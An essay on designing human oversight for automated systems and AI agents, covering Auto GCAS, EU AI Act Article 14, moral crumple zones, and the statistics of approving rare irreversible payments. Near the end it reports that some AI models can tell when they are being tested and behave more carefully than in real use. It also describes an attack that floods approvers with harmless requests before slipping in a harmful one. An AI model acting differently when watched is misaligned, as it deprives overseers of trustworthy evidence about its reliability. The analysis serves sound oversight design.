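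In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn on a training flight over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up before he regained consciousness.

Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test*, list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interfering, so the collision avoidance system waits until almost the last moment to intervene. The pilot can also override it.

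Auto GCAS is a clear counterexample to the view that a person should approve every grave action, since few actions at work are graver than taking control of an aircraft from its pilot. It is still consistent with tying delegation to reversibility, because a needless climb usually wastes only a few seconds before the pilot can descend again, while failing to climb when necessary destroys the aircraft and often kills the pilot.

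### How the four procedures compare

| | Time available | Who or what notices an error | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical pause | Usually minutes | Anyone on the team | No, once the surgeon has cut |
| Staged software release | Minutes to days | Monitoring software, then engineers | Usually, except for effects such as lost data or sent messages |
| Trading limits and cancellation | A fraction of a second before the trade, about 30 minutes after it | Software before the trade, either party after it | Only if the price was far enough off |
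| Auto GCAS | A second or two | The aircraft's computer | A needless climb, yes; a crash, no |

Only the surgical team stops every time for people to agree. It has time to stop, and its members have information that no computer in the room has. Safin and Balta recommend fixed checkpoints of this kind where designers know in advance which step needs review, partly because an auditor can then tell where the review should have happened. Brokers and pilots need checks faster than a person can make them, so people decide beforehand what the machine will block or do.

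An accounts department may need several of these arrangements for a single agent. Two people could confirm any change to a supplier's bank details before the first payment, much as a surgical team uses its checklist. The bank could enforce a daily limit on total payments, and the agent could have standing permission to freeze a payment. None of this proves that the procedures would work as well in an office. Of the four, only the surgical checklist has a before-and-after comparison of results in this section, and that comparison shows how much can depend on how people carry out a procedure.

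### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply AI systems classed as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The supplier can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

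The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

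The AI Act's requirement about automation bias is weak because suppliers only have to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias. In Skitka's experiment, students who were taught about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions but were no better at noticing what the aid had missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on suppliers when the design of the system and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how much time a clerk has for each case.

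Article 14 does not itself require suppliers to make a system's effects reversible, so the power to reverse an output matters most when the output is a recommendation or a record. The "safe state" makes the stop button more useful. When stopped during a payment run, for example, the agent should finish or cancel the payment in progress and leave a list of who has and hasn't been paid.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor a process and step in, without being a necessary part of every decision. Having to click "approve" does not make a manager an overseer if they never exercise judgement. On this view, a clerk who reads the payment queue and can delete lines may provide better oversight than a manager who signs everything. This agrees with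 the earlier calculation for a hold.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have verified it separately. If each would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches, both would confirm only 16%, assuming the same resemblances don't tend to fool them both. EU or national law can waive the requirement where it is considered disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

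None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them mainly because the technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing them were late:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

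Most high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The main difficulty with AI agents is working out whether the Act classes them as high-risk. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define "agent". The legal duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that matches invoices and triggers payments usually is not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

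The accounts agent would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even though it can move money irreversibly. The Act protects people's health, safety and rights, while the money at risk mostly belongs to the company. A department that wants safeguards for its payments will have to choose them itself. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

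Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that auditors can verify many technical requirements with checklists, but that effective human oversight is much harder to assess this way. The Ontario hospitals illustrate the danger of relying on checklists, since they reported almost perfect use of theirs but saw little improvement. An auditor would learn more by planting errors among an agent's decisions and counting how many the overseer stops.

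### Blame without control

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, doubts that many overseers will be able to do what the law expects of them. Her argument concerns public authorities that use AI, such as border guards and tax offices. A civil servant can be formally accountable for a decision without the understanding or time to influence it, which Fink calls setting the human up for failure.

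When such a decision goes wrong, the overseer is the obvious person to blame. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France 447, whose pilots had to take over from failed automation in conditions they had not trained for.

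The same could happen to a finance manager who has an hour to approve 200 payments, which gives her 18 seconds for each. If one of them goes to a fraudster, the records will show her signature but not who set her workload. Her employer may find this convenient, because it can discipline her and leave the process as it is.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a way to judge whether the blame is fair. It argues that an overseer needs enough power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The first three are also its conditions for moral responsibility. If the manager can't learn in 18 seconds whether a supplier is genuine, she is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for missing the fake, even if she is accountable for it under her contract.

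The Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time separately, and even a well-trained manager with full authority cannot properly review a payment in 18 seconds. An organisation could state how long a proper review takes and cap the number of reviews accordingly. If a proper review takes three minutes, she can do 20 in an hour, and the other 180 payments need a different safeguard.

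Fink thinks human oversight works best when an organisation decides what it is for and gives people tasks they do well. In her view, people are poor at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they can listen to someone affected by a decision, who may have an explanation that is not in the file. Safin and Balta cite research by Diebel et al. (2025) in which people considered decisions fully delegated to AI less fair than those in which a person remained involved.

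This kind of oversight often depends on having time to change the decision. If a benefits office listens to a recipient only after it stops her payments, it may restore the money but not the home she has lost, which an earlier hearing could have prevented. Fink also warns against using a human overseer as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. It has no legal force. Its companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles. The last, on human oversight, is that people should make decisions at defined points, which depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the agent's action. Users can relax the approval requirements if an agent proves reliable.

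This is considerably closer than Article 14 to the case for tying delegation to reversibility. Article 14 lists the abilities an overseer needs but does not sort actions by whether people can undo them. The Consensus also treats stopping an agent and reversing its effects as one requirement. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. In an accounts department, that might be the department, its software supplier or both, and it would help them to agree which before a bad payment run.

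Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approving every action is already wearing people out. They also cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that exploit this fatigue. An attacker could flood a manager with harmless requests until she stops reading them, then slip in a harmful one with an innocent-looking summary. A department that counts only accidental errors would underestimate how badly its approval gate might perform.

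Fatigue also makes a long run of approvals poor evidence for relaxing the requirement. The department needs an independent count of errors, for example from an auditor who checks a random sample thoroughly.

The agent's record can also become outdated. The Consensus has a separate principle on checking that an agent still behaves as it did when its users validated it, since its memory, inputs and surroundings change. A new model or payment tool may make last year's record irrelevant. The department can respond as software engineers do, by giving the changed agent a small share of the work first and restoring the old approval rules.

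### Evidence for rare, irreversible actions

The principle does not specify how reliable an agent must be. A department can measure an agent's reliability on common actions by counting errors, but rare actions provide few cases to count.

Suppose the department makes 50 instant payments a year, each of $500,000, and could not recover any of them. A thorough review costs $300 per payment and catches 60% of errors. By the rule for approval gates, the review is worth its cost unless the agent gets fewer than one payment in 1,000 wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the department would need about 3,000 payments in a row without an error, which would take 60 years.

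A less demanding standard does not help much. Someone who begins with no idea of the error rate, and considers every rate equally likely, can use a formula that goes back to Laplace. After *n* payments without an error, the chance that the next one is wrong is

1 / (*n* + 2)

After a perfect first year, that is 1 in 52, which is still about 19 times too high. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 998 payments, or 20 years. The department could start from a more favourable assumption, but it would need evidence for it.

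Thousands of small payments without an error are some evidence that an AI agent can handle large ones. They show that the agent reads account numbers correctly, and it presumably reads them no worse on a large invoice. They are much weaker evidence that it will catch fraud on large invoices, because a criminal will prepare a fake invoice for $500,000 more carefully than one for $500. Other companies' records have a similar limit, and if those companies use the same AI model, a trick that fools one company's agent may also fool the others.

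The department can learn faster by testing the agent on the situations in which it is most likely to fail. Suppose that fraud is the only serious danger and that one large payment request in 50 is fraudulent. The agent then meets the standard if it accepts fewer than one fake in 20. If it rejects 59 realistic fakes in a row on a copy of the payment system, the department can be 95% confident that it meets the standard. This test takes a few days instead of 60 years. Auto GCAS also needed this kind of test, because it would have taken too long to wait for enough pilots to fly towards the ground by accident.

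The result depends on how realistic the fakes are and on the estimate of one in 50. Criminals will also invent fakes that the testers did not think of, and may repeat whichever one works. Bengio and colleagues warn that some AI models can tell when they are being tested, so the agent might be more careful in the rehearsal than with real money. So if the test succeeds, the department should first try less supervision where it can limit the loss, perhaps on payments of $5,000.

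The company has little reason to rush to end human review of its largest payments. Reviewing all 50 costs $15,000 a year, so the reviews pay for themselves if they stop one bad payment in 33 years. Because these payments are rare, the agent's reliability is hard to prove, but reviewing them is also cheap, and a manager who reviews about one a week has time to telephone the supplier.
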